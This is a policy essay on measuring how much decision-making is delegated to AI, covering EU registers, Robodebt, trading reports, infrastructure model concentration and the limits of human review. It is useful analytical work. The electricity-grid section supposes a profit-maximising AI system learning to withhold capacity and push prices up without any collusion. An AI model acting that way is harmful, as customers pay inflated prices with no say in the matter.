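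The EU will legally require registration in its planned database of high-risk AI, but the database will take years to fill. The AI Act defines as high-risk many systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and public benefits. *Article 49* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to register these systems before selling them or putting them into service. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but most private companies do not have to. A bank's AI system for assessing borrowers could therefore appear only once, under its developer's name, regardless of how many banks use it.

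The registration duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the areas above, so the duty has little practical effect before then. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems intended for public authorities into compliance. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

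The public will also see only part of the database. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, according to the text of the Act on SpringLex, a legal website. Providers can decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it poses no significant danger. They still have to register it, but the European Union has dropped the requirement to summarize their reasons. Those summaries would have helped to measure delegation, since a common reason for exemption is that the AI only prepares a decision for a person.

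### What one more field would add

The number of automated systems an agency uses can overstate or understate changes in how much it delegates to them. A hypothetical benefits agency makes 3 million decisions a year. In the first year, its main claims system recommends outcomes in 2 million cases, which officials approve. In the second year, the agency buys 20 small tools, which decide 10,000 minor cases. In the third year, it buys nothing but changes a setting so that the claims system decides most cases alone.

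| Year | Systems listed | AI decides alone | AI recommends, official approves | Official decides without AI | Fully automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 40 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 990,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 40 | 1,510,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 | 50.3% |

A register that only lists systems would show AI use doubling in the second year, when almost nothing changed, and staying flat in the third, when half of the decisions passed from officials to AI. Adding a field for the number of decisions made each year at each level of human involvement would make this shift visible. Agencies usually count their cases already for budgets and performance targets, so the main extra work would be sorting them by who made the decision.

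The field would also let auditors start with the few systems that decide millions of cases instead of treating 3,611 entries alike. If several countries used the same levels, researchers could compare measures such as the share of disability claims that people still decide in each country.

Agencies would have to include the decisions they make without AI, and the categories would need tighter definitions than the Digital Services Act provides. It would help to separate cases where an official opened the file from cases where the official only approved a list. Showing that the official exercised judgement would still require separate evidence, since rules requiring human oversight can't guarantee it.

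### What the records would have revealed about Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments, in full operation from 2016 to 2019. It compared the income people reported to the welfare agency every two weeks with their annual income in tax office records. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

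This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would truthfully report no income for the second half. The system would spread the A$26,000 evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and flag A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight they were out of work. The government later accepted that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. In 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million to some 373,000 people, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

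An AI inventory might well have left out Robodebt, because dividing annual income by 26 isn't AI by most definitions. The EU's AI Act, for instance, is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A register like the Dutch one would include Robodebt, but perhaps only as an update to income matching that the agency had done for years.

A count of decisions by level of human involvement would have revealed much more. Before the scheme, officials reviewed about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. At its peak, the automated system started about that many reviews in a week. A minister, journalist or member of parliament who saw a fiftyfold increase in reviews alongside a collapse in human involvement would have had good reason to ask what had replaced the officials' enquiries. But ministers had presented the expected savings as a success,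 so people could also have seen the same increase as good news.

Measuring how much of the process was delegated to machines would not have shown that the debts were false. An official applying the averaging formula by hand would have got the same wrong answer, so adding people to the process could have lowered the automated share without helping anyone. A database modelled on the one required by the Digital Services Act would have contained hundreds of thousands of entries marked "overpayment" and "fully automated". Privacy rules would have kept each person's fortnightly earnings out of the database, so nobody could have used it to recalculate a debt.

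People also never lost formal control of Robodebt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but ministers and senior officials went ahead anyway. They were able to stop the scheme in 2019, when a court case forced them to act. In this sense, it was an ordinary abuse of power that automation made much larger. But the people who received the debts did lose influence. Officials would once have had to prove that a debt was owed, whereas recipients now had to disprove it through a website, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

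Appeals gave the best early warning. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly overturned debts because averaged income did not prove that the person owed money. The government did not challenge these rulings in court, and the tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at that level, so each successful appeal helped almost no one except the person who brought it. Published figures on the number of appeals and the share that succeeded, broken down by how the debt was calculated, could have exposed the flaw more than two years before the scheme ended.

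## Delegation in financial transactions and critical infrastructure

Since January 2018, MiFID II, a package of EU rules on financial markets, has required banks and investment firms to tell regulators who or what decided on the trades they report. Under *Title IV Transaction Reporting* (2016), firms must identify the people and algorithms responsible for the investment decision (what to buy or sell) and the execution decision (how to carry out the order, for example on which exchange). Because firms have to report the trades people decided on as well as the automated ones, regulators already have the total needed to calculate the share decided by algorithms. AI companies' usage records lack a comparable total.

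A firm that trades with its own money can report different combinations of people and algorithms, which *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements*, a guide for users of trading software, sets out:

| Investment decision | Execution decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A trader decides to buy shares and places the order by hand |
| Person | Algorithm | A trader decides to buy 100,000 shares, and software splits the order into small pieces over the day |
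| Algorithm | Person | A model selects the shares, and a dealer negotiates the purchase |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | Software picks its own trades all day and places them |

The investment decision matters more for gradual disempowerment than the execution decision, because a firm that lets software pick shares has delegated the choice of which companies to back, while a trader who lets software split up an order has given up very little. A regulator could calculate a delegation rate by dividing the number of trades with an algorithm entered in the investment field by the number with that field filled in at all.

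No figure of this kind seems to be published regularly, although regulators use the reports for other statistics. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, used them to calculate that 75–80% of European share trading takes place on order books (ESMA, 2026). An older ESMA study, *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014), used other data and found that high-frequency trading's share of the value traded depended heavily on the definition. The share was 24% when ESMA counted only firms that specialised in high-frequency trading, and 43% when it counted any firm that changed or cancelled its orders fast enough.

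### Why the algorithm fields could mislead

The EU defines algorithmic trading broadly. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), the definition covers any trade in which an algorithm determines some aspect of the order other than where to send it or how to process it afterwards. Manta and Marinai explain in *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* that a trade can still qualify when a human is involved. Finextra's *Don’t be fooled by statistics* notes that even a stop order, which sells a share automatically if its price falls to a set level, could count. Almost all professional traders use such tools, so a high share of algorithmic trading would be weak evidence of AI use.

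Each field also allows only one answer. If a person and an algorithm both contributed, the firm has to name whichever had primary responsibility. Finance Magnates gives the example of a broker whose platform accepts or refuses trades within limits that an employee set. The broker could name either one, so two brokers with identical software could report delegation rates of 0% and 100%. Market makers, which continually offer to buy and sell, have a similar problem. They don't aim to invest, but Finextra's *Do you invest or do you execute* describes how their software may trade to rebalance their holdings, which looks like an investment decision.

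The fields also omit some decisions. Firms generally leave the investment field empty when the client made the decision. If a pensioner's AI agent picks shares and orders them through a broker, the report will identify the pensioner as the client and omit the agent. According to ESMA (2020), a firm that uses another firm's algorithm must also leave out that algorithm's code and report only its own employee or algorithm that chose to use it. If fifty firms rented the same trading algorithm, their reports could appear to show fifty separate decisions.

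Regulators could fix some of this fairly easily. Firms already give each algorithm an identifier, and they could add codes showing who supplied it and whether it follows fixed rules or learned its behaviour from data. The reports would still cover only trades in financial instruments. They would omit a bank's decision to refuse a mortgage or cut off credit to a small business, which affects people more directly than most share trades.

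### How much autonomy British firms give AI

Surveys cover lending, insurance and customer service as well as trading. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked 118 firms about their uses of AI. Of these uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 16% of their uses as highly important to the business.

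The regulators repeated the survey in 2026, with new questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 answered the questions on agents |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Highest level of autonomy | 2% of AI uses | 2% of firms |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
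| Outside suppliers' share of the most important systems | 35% | 53% |

The autonomy figures for 2024 and 2026 are both 2%, but they don't show that autonomy stayed level while adoption grew, because the first is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms. The 2026 figure also represents only about two firms, so three more would have raised it to 5%. The regulators warn against direct comparisons because different firms took part.

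Neither figure is a share of decisions. The fully autonomous 2% of uses could account for most of a bank's decisions by number if they include a fraud filter that checks millions of card payments a day.

Even the lower levels of autonomy in the 2026 survey include a lot of delegation. Agents gave decision support at 80% of firms, and at 46% they could also act within predefined rules. An agent with this narrow autonomy can still make decisions that a clerk might once have made, such as freezing a customer's account because a payment matches a rule. At 22% of firms, agents needed a person's approval for certain actions, so they could presumably take others without it.

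According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, which comes to about 58% of all firms. Differences in definition probably explain the gap between this figure and the British 2%. The British survey counted only agents that started and completed actions with little human involvement at the time, so a bank's agents that act within fixed rules could count as autonomous in one survey and not in the other.

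Firms are most cautious about decisions that move money. No more than 9% of the British firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. As *AI as Normal Technology* would predict, firms are keeping people in charge where mistakes are expensive.

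Firms' reliance on suppliers is less reassuring. Outside companies provide over half of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and the three largest cloud and computing suppliers account for 79% of the relationships firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Even a bank where people make every trade could depend on a few companies for the information those people see.

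### What financial regulators monitor

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, asked its members in early 2025 how they track AI. It received 28 responses, including one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that fewer than half collected data every year and none did so more often. Even annual collection is slow for a technology that went from almost unused to dominant in some OpenAI departments within about four months.

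Authorities also define AI differently. Some use the EU's definition, some have their own and a few have none. If two banks each buy a model and modify it, one may report it as a supplier's and the other as its own, so a rise in dependence on suppliers could go unrecorded.

The FSB proposes indicators that measure delegation much more directly than a count of firms using AI. They cover how far firms automate decisions, how often people take part in them, and how much autonomy AI has in trading, lending and the allocation of investments. To measure dependence on suppliers, it suggests counting how many critical AI services rely on the same supplier or closely connected ones, and how many systemically important banks use AI from outside suppliers for critical operations. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth whether firms could replace their suppliers.

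According to the FSB, direct measures of how AI models interact in markets don't yet exist, but service interruptions offer some indirect evidence. The FSB cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This method doesn't require surveying investors about their reliance on ChatGPT, but it measures dependence better than delegation because it can't distinguish investors who let ChatGPT choose their trades from those who only used it to read the news.

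TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that in June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 practices for managing AI in financial firms, some of them aimed at agents that plan and carry out complex tasks independently. Better management inside each bank would help, but a bank can't tell from its own records how many of its competitors depend on the same model.

### Purchases by AI agents

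Statistics on AI shopping can combine different degrees of delegation. Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 orders. In 160 of them, the customer clicked a link in a chatbot's answer and bought the product as usual. In another 30, an agent filled the basket and the customer approved it. In 10, an agent chose the product and paid under a standing instruction, such as "buy printer ink when it runs low". The shop could truthfully report that AI influenced 20% of its orders, although agents completed only 1% without the customer approving the purchase.

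A visit to a shop that began in a chatbot counts as adoption, because the person still decides whether to buy. It can also involve agenda control, since the chatbot selected which shops to mention, but we can't tell from the sale alone how many alternatives the customer considered. A payment that an AI makes under a standing instruction counts as delegation, even if the amount is tiny.

The British survey's upper bound of 9% for agents that trade, make payments or approve outcomes covers only financial firms' own agents, not their customers' personal agents. A bank may be unable to distinguish payments made by a customer's agent from those the customer makes.

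Payment systems could record whether a customer approved each purchase or left it to an AI agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard announced in 2025, has one signed record for a basket the customer approved and another for conditions the customer set in advance. It can also show the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. If shops and banks adopted such a standard widely, they could publish the number and value of purchases at each level of approval. These figures would come close to the measure of unsupervised AI spending that Kulveit and colleagues want, at least for household purchases.

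The totals would still need interpretation. An agent that spends £40 a week on groceries from its owner's list has little discretion, while one that chooses a £40 insurance policy may determine whether its owner can rebuild after a fire.

### Electricity, water, telecoms and transport

Infrastructure operators can use AI to forecast, to advise staff or to control equipment. Forecasting involves the least delegation. Grid operators use machine learning to predict demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and staff then decide which power stations to run. They still depend on the forecasts, because if the demand forecast is 2,000 megawatts too low, they will schedule too little power.

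Google's Green Light recommends timings for traffic lights, and city engineers decide whether to use them. Tesla's Autobidder goes further by bidding the electricity stored in large batteries into the market and operating the batteries accordingly. Water companies can similarly use AI for tasks such as spotting leaks, suggesting when to run pumps, or switching the pumps on and off.

An AI system can go from advising staff to controlling equipment while its purpose stays the same, so a register that lists systems only by purpose would miss the change. In 2016, Google DeepMind built an AI system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff applied them. By 2018, a later version was applying the settings itself, partly because staff had found it too laborious to do so by hand. Staff could still take over at any time.

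Infrastructure relied on automation long before modern AI. For decades, software has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds, which no person could do by hand. A useful denominator for measuring delegation would exclude these adjustments and count the decisions that control-room staff make, such as whether to start a power station, close a valve or cut off a district to protect the rest of the network.

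Transport and telecoms already have scales for how much they delegate to machines. Railways grade automation from trains with a driver to trains with no staff on board. UITP, an association of public transport operators, has counted the kilometres of fully automated metro line, and the total passed 1,000 in 2018. Most of this is conventional automation rather than AI, but it shows that an industry can agree on levels and count how much of its network is at each one. TM Forum, a telecoms industry group, rates networks from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, which is full automation. Operators largely assess their own networks, and a network's average level could hide full automation of one critical function.

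Comparable public figures for electricity and water are much harder to find, and the EU's planned database of high-risk AI won't fill the gap. The AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but providers register these systems with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database. Official guidance mainly concerns safety. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from American, Australian and other security agencies, advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions and make sure systems can fail safely. It doesn't include a recommendation to report how many decisions AI makes.

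### When better decisions make a grid less efficient

When each company gets better at making decisions, everyone can end up worse off. The RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) models an electricity grid as a game in which players pursue their own interests. In this model, the spread of AI could lower efficiency if nothing restricts what the players can do, enough of them use AI, and clearly inefficient decisions are possible.

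A simpler example, separate from RAND's model, shows how this could happen. Five companies can each generate 100 megawatts at a cost of £20 per megawatt-hour. Customers need 400 megawatts, and any shortfall must come from a back-up plant that costs £200 per megawatt-hour to run. The most expensive plant in use sets the price for everyone.

| Companies that hold back half their capacity | Cheap power on offer | Price per megawatt-hour | Cost of generation per hour |
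|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 MW | £20 | £8,000 |
| 2 | 400 MW | £20 | £8,000 |
| 3 | 350 MW | £200 | £17,000 |

When three companies hold back capacity, each earns a profit of £9,000 an hour on the 50 megawatts it still sells, up from nothing. If any one of them offered its full capacity again, the price would drop back to £20 and its profit would disappear. An AI system told to maximise profit could discover this by trial and error, without contacting competitors. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers with a similar result, in which trading programs that never communicated could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to one another.

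All three of RAND's conditions matter in this example. A rule that companies must offer all their available power would prevent the shortage, and so would limiting AI to two companies. If the back-up plant were as cheap as the others, holding back power would waste nothing. When the third company adopted AI, the share of companies using it would rise from 40% to 60%, which might look like steady progress, but the cost of generation would more than double.

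Companies can do this without AI, as human traders did when they withheld electricity in California in 2000 and 2001 and drove up prices. The RAND result is also theoretical, so it can't show that any real grid is close to such a threshold. But it gives regulators a reason to ask how many competing companies have delegated their bidding, and what the rules allow the software to do, before they judge whether a rising delegation rate is good or bad. The owners in this example haven't lost control, since the AI does what they want, but their customers pay higher prices and have no say in the matter.

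### A register of critical functions

A government that wanted to know how far its infrastructure depended on AI could start with a list of functions that people can't do without for long. For each one, the operator would report what AI does, who supplies it and how many people the function serves. Some invented entries show what this might look like:

| Function | AI's role | Product supplier | Underlying model | People served |
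|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing electricity supply | Forecasts demand | Company P | Model X | 8 million |
| Running water pumps | Controls the pumps, staff can intervene | Company Q | Model X | 2 million |
| Dispatching ambulances | Recommends a vehicle, a person decides | Company R | Model Y | 5 million |

The column for the underlying model is essential because a fault in Model X could affect customers of both Company P and Company Q, even though the companies may be competitors with no apparent connection. The register should also record how long the operator could manage without the AI and which cloud services are shared, since two different models may run in the same data centre.

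The delegation rate for each function can be weighted by the number of people served. Adding these numbers across functions wouldn't make sense, because the same person uses electricity, water and ambulances. Counting people also undervalues some services. A pumping station that supplies 20,000 people and the region's only burns unit may need more protection than one that supplies 50,000 households.

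The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already provides a partial precedent. It requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and, for services that support critical functions, to record how hard it would be to replace the supplier. Regulators could add each AI system's level of control and underlying model to this register, then ask energy and water companies to keep a similar one. The FSB's proposed registers of critical AI services would serve much the same purpose.

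Publishing every entry would be unwise, because a list of which water companies rely on which model would help attackers. Regulators could keep individual entries confidential and publish aggregate figures, such as the number of people whose water supply depends on AI control and the share of them who depend on the most widely used model.

### Ten operators and one model

Suppose ten water companies each serve a million people, and each lets AI make 20% of its control-room decisions. The national delegation rate is 20%, whether the companies use ten unrelated models or all use the same one. Suppose also that each model has a 1% chance per year of a faulty update that interrupts the water supply of every company using it.

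| | Ten unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation rate | 20% | 20% |
| Expected number of people affected per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that at least one company fails | About 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | Practically zero | 1% |

When water companies use unrelated models, failures are more frequent but usually affect only one company, and its neighbours can send engineers and tankers. If the companies share a model, failures happen only about once a century, but each one leaves ten million people without water and no neighbour able to help. Neither the delegation rate nor the expected number of people affected shows this difference.

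Economists have a standard measure of concentration that does. If s_j is the share of AI-controlled service that relies on model j, weighted by the number of people served, then:

H = sum(s_j²)

The effective number of models is 1/H. It is 10 if the ten companies each use a different model and 1 if they all share one. If six companies use Model X and the other four each use a different model, H is 0.36 + 0.04, or 0.4, so the effective number is 2.5, although the register lists five models. If the register recorded only the product suppliers, the calculation could give 10 when the effective number of models is 1.

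The British survey's figures on market share are a rough version of this measure. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. But a firm could name a supplier whether it used the supplier's model to draft emails or to approve loans, so the figures don't measure how much decision-making depended on each supplier.

A shared model isn't always the worse choice. One large supplier may be able to afford much better testing and security than ten small ones. If that cut the chance of a faulty update from 1% to 0.1% a year, the expected number of people affected would fall from 100,000 to 10,000, and a national failure would be a tenth as likely as in the table.

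Better testing would not reduce the supplier's bargaining power. If one of ten suppliers doubled its price or refused to change how its model balanced leaks against energy costs, a water company could switch to another whose model had already worked well elsewhere. A sole supplier could do the same to all ten companies at once, and the government would have to consider the water supply of ten million people before rejecting its terms. The supplier would have this influence even though no company had delegated more than a fifth of its decisions.

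## Whether human review still decides anything

Official records can accurately show that a person gave the final approval even when an AI made the decision in practice. This happens, for example, when a benefits officer approves 300 AI recommendations in a morning and would have approved anything the system recommended.

The simplest way for an agency to check whether human reviewers still affect decisions is to calculate the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change or reject. The agency can also measure how long reviewers spend on each case, or plant cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

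### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose an AI system gives an agency 10,000 recommendations, and 200 of them are wrong. Reviewers reject 50 of the wrong ones and accept everything else, so three quarters of the errors get through. The override rate is 0.5%, and the agency could truthfully report that its staff agreed with the AI 99.5% of the time, which would look like a good system under human supervision.

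The same override rate could come from very different offices:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss most errors | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0.5% | 150 |
| Better AI, careful reviewers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Reviewers reject cases at random | 200 | 1 | 49 | 0.5% | 199 |

If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and f the share of correct ones that they reject, the override rate is:

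O = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The agency can read O from its records but needs other evidence to find p, s and f. A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good, either. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

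### Planted errors and blind audits

The agency could estimate s by adding 100 cases with known errors to the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers reject 25 of them, their catch rate is about 25%. Assuming they never reject a correct recommendation, their 50 rejections in real cases imply about 200 real errors. With only 100 planted cases, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, so the number of real errors could be between about 145 and 285. This estimate is imprecise but far more informative than the override rate alone.

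Airports already test security staff this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The planted cases have to be rare as well as realistic, because people tend to miss what they're searching for more often when it seldom appears. If one case in five contained a planted error, reviewers would probably become more alert and score better than they do in normal work.

A reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the post that suggested such tests, points out that the tests will tend to cover failures people expect and can easily specify. They also leave out the incentives inside an organisation. A reviewer may spot a mistake but say nothing for fear of liability, or report it to a manager who takes weeks to respond.

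Audits of real cases can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. In the example, 150 of the 9,950 accepted recommendations are wrong, so an auditor who re-examined a random sample of 500 accepted recommendations would expect to find seven or eight errors. The auditor should decide each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, since seeing it first may lead the auditor to make the same mistake as the reviewer.

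Another option is to have reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a measure based on this, which counts how often wrong AI output leads reviewers to change an initially correct judgement. This separates the AI's influence from the reviewers' own mistakes. Answering twice takes longer, so an agency might do this only for a random sample of cases.

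### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system gave no warning.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

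| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The experiment is strong evidence that specialists can follow bad advice on work they know well, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in hospitals, where users might quickly stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

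*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably measured in odds), while wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided. The review also notes that people defer more when advice is hard to verify, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more.

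The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. An office could therefore raise or lower its override rate by changing a form. For example, reviewers will probably approve more if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation.

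Training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task. The cadets made a choice, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They showed less of the bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. But the cadets were volunteers earning a small course credit, nobody's life depended on their answers, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove the training caused the difference.

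Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these mistakes when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better AI could therefore weaken review. If the system with 200 errors improved until it made only 50, reviewers might see so few that their catch rate fell from 25% to 10%. Undetected errors would fall from 150 to 45, so the public would get better decisions, but reviewers would change only five decisions in 10,000, down from 50. An agency that tracked only errors would see steady improvement while its staff lost nearly all their influence over outcomes, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to look.

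### Laws that rely on human oversight

Many laws treat human review as the main protection against bad automated decisions. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and gives those people a right to human intervention. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the people who oversee those systems must be able to understand them, stay aware of automation bias and override the output.

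Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. They also shift responsibility from the vendors and senior officials who chose the algorithm to the front-line worker who approved its output. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their planned form of oversight works. The public would be able to review and reject the plan before it takes effect.

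*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that supports Green. A risk score failed to make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened racial disparities, because people anchored on the score. But the same work cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. People don't always defer, so it seems better to test oversight in each office than to assume that it works or fails everywhere.

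These laws also affect the statistics, because extra legal duties for fully automated decisions give companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process, even one with no time to consider each case. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. To apply that test, a court needs to know how often lenders depart from the score, and ideally how often they do so when the score is wrong.

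### How many cases people can check

Reviewers can't properly decide cases they have no time to read. Suppose an AI system makes 20,000 recommendations a day, and 40 reviewers each have six hours a day to check them. At four minutes a case, they can check 40 × 6 × 60 / 4 = 3,600 cases, or 18%. Checking every case would take 223 reviewers. If the files show that a person approved all 20,000, the reviewers spent no more than about 43 seconds on the average case.

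Journalists or members of parliament could make this calculation from staff numbers and caseloads, without access to the software. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. The system used simple matching rather than modern AI, but the average review time would be just as informative if the system were a language model.

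A reviewer can do a real check in a few seconds, such as noticing that a form has no signature. Publishing the spread of review times as well as the average, and comparing easy cases with hard ones, would help. If reviewers spend ten seconds on both, they are probably not reading the hard ones.

The effect of limited time depends on which cases people read. If the 40 reviewers choose 3,600 cases at random and catch 25% of the errors in them, they catch 4.5% of all errors. If a filter sends them the riskiest cases, which contain 60% of the errors, they catch 15% of all errors at the same rate. The filter more than triples the number of errors they catch, but it also determines which decisions people see, and the AI system under review may be the filter.

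### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic's workforce has already reached these limits. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that in August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents' hours had overtaken employees' only in March. The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) gives a ratio of 19 to 1 in the research organisation.

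The ratio covers only sessions that employees started themselves. It adds up the hours of agents that run at the same time, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week. It measures activity rather than decisions, so it does not mean that AI makes six sevenths of Anthropic's choices.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. For non-technical employees, it would take half the working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

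| Department | Hours needed to read a week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours could read less than a tenth of the output. Managers don't read everything their staff write either, and much of an agent's output is intermediate work that nobody needs to see. But checking a contract or a piece of code takes much longer than reading it.

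In interactive sessions, agents were waiting for a person about 80% of the time. Without that waiting, the sessions would finish five times as fast, so companies have a strong reason to let agents skip approvals. Experienced Claude Code users already do this more often than new ones. Hochstein also reports an engineer's complaint that agents ask for help as urgently with trivial problems as with serious ones, which makes it harder for people to focus on the serious ones.

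Employees have responded by supervising less directly. The share of their interactive sessions spent managing agents, called "meta-work" in the study, rose from 10% to 22%. Meta-work includes building dashboards, writing instructions and having one agent review another's output. Someone who reads only the second agent's summary may still set the goals, but has handed over most of the checking.

So far there is little sign that quality has suffered. The study compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often staff later deleted or reversed it. This is fairly good evidence against a surge in obvious mistakes, but it can't rule out unnoticed faults, which would be more common if fewer people read the code.

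The supply of future reviewers is a more serious concern. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, while hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy. As Hochstein points out, senior engineers begin as junior ones, so fewer people may acquire the judgement needed to check what agents produce.

Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more than most employers do. Outsiders can't reproduce its figures because it hasn't released the underlying data. Its experience is most useful as an early example of how quickly the agents' output can exceed what people have time to read.

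### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting unit of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both handled similar numbers of targets, staff time per target fell by about 99%. Much of the saving may have come from gathering and merging data, so the time spent judging whether to strike may have fallen by less.

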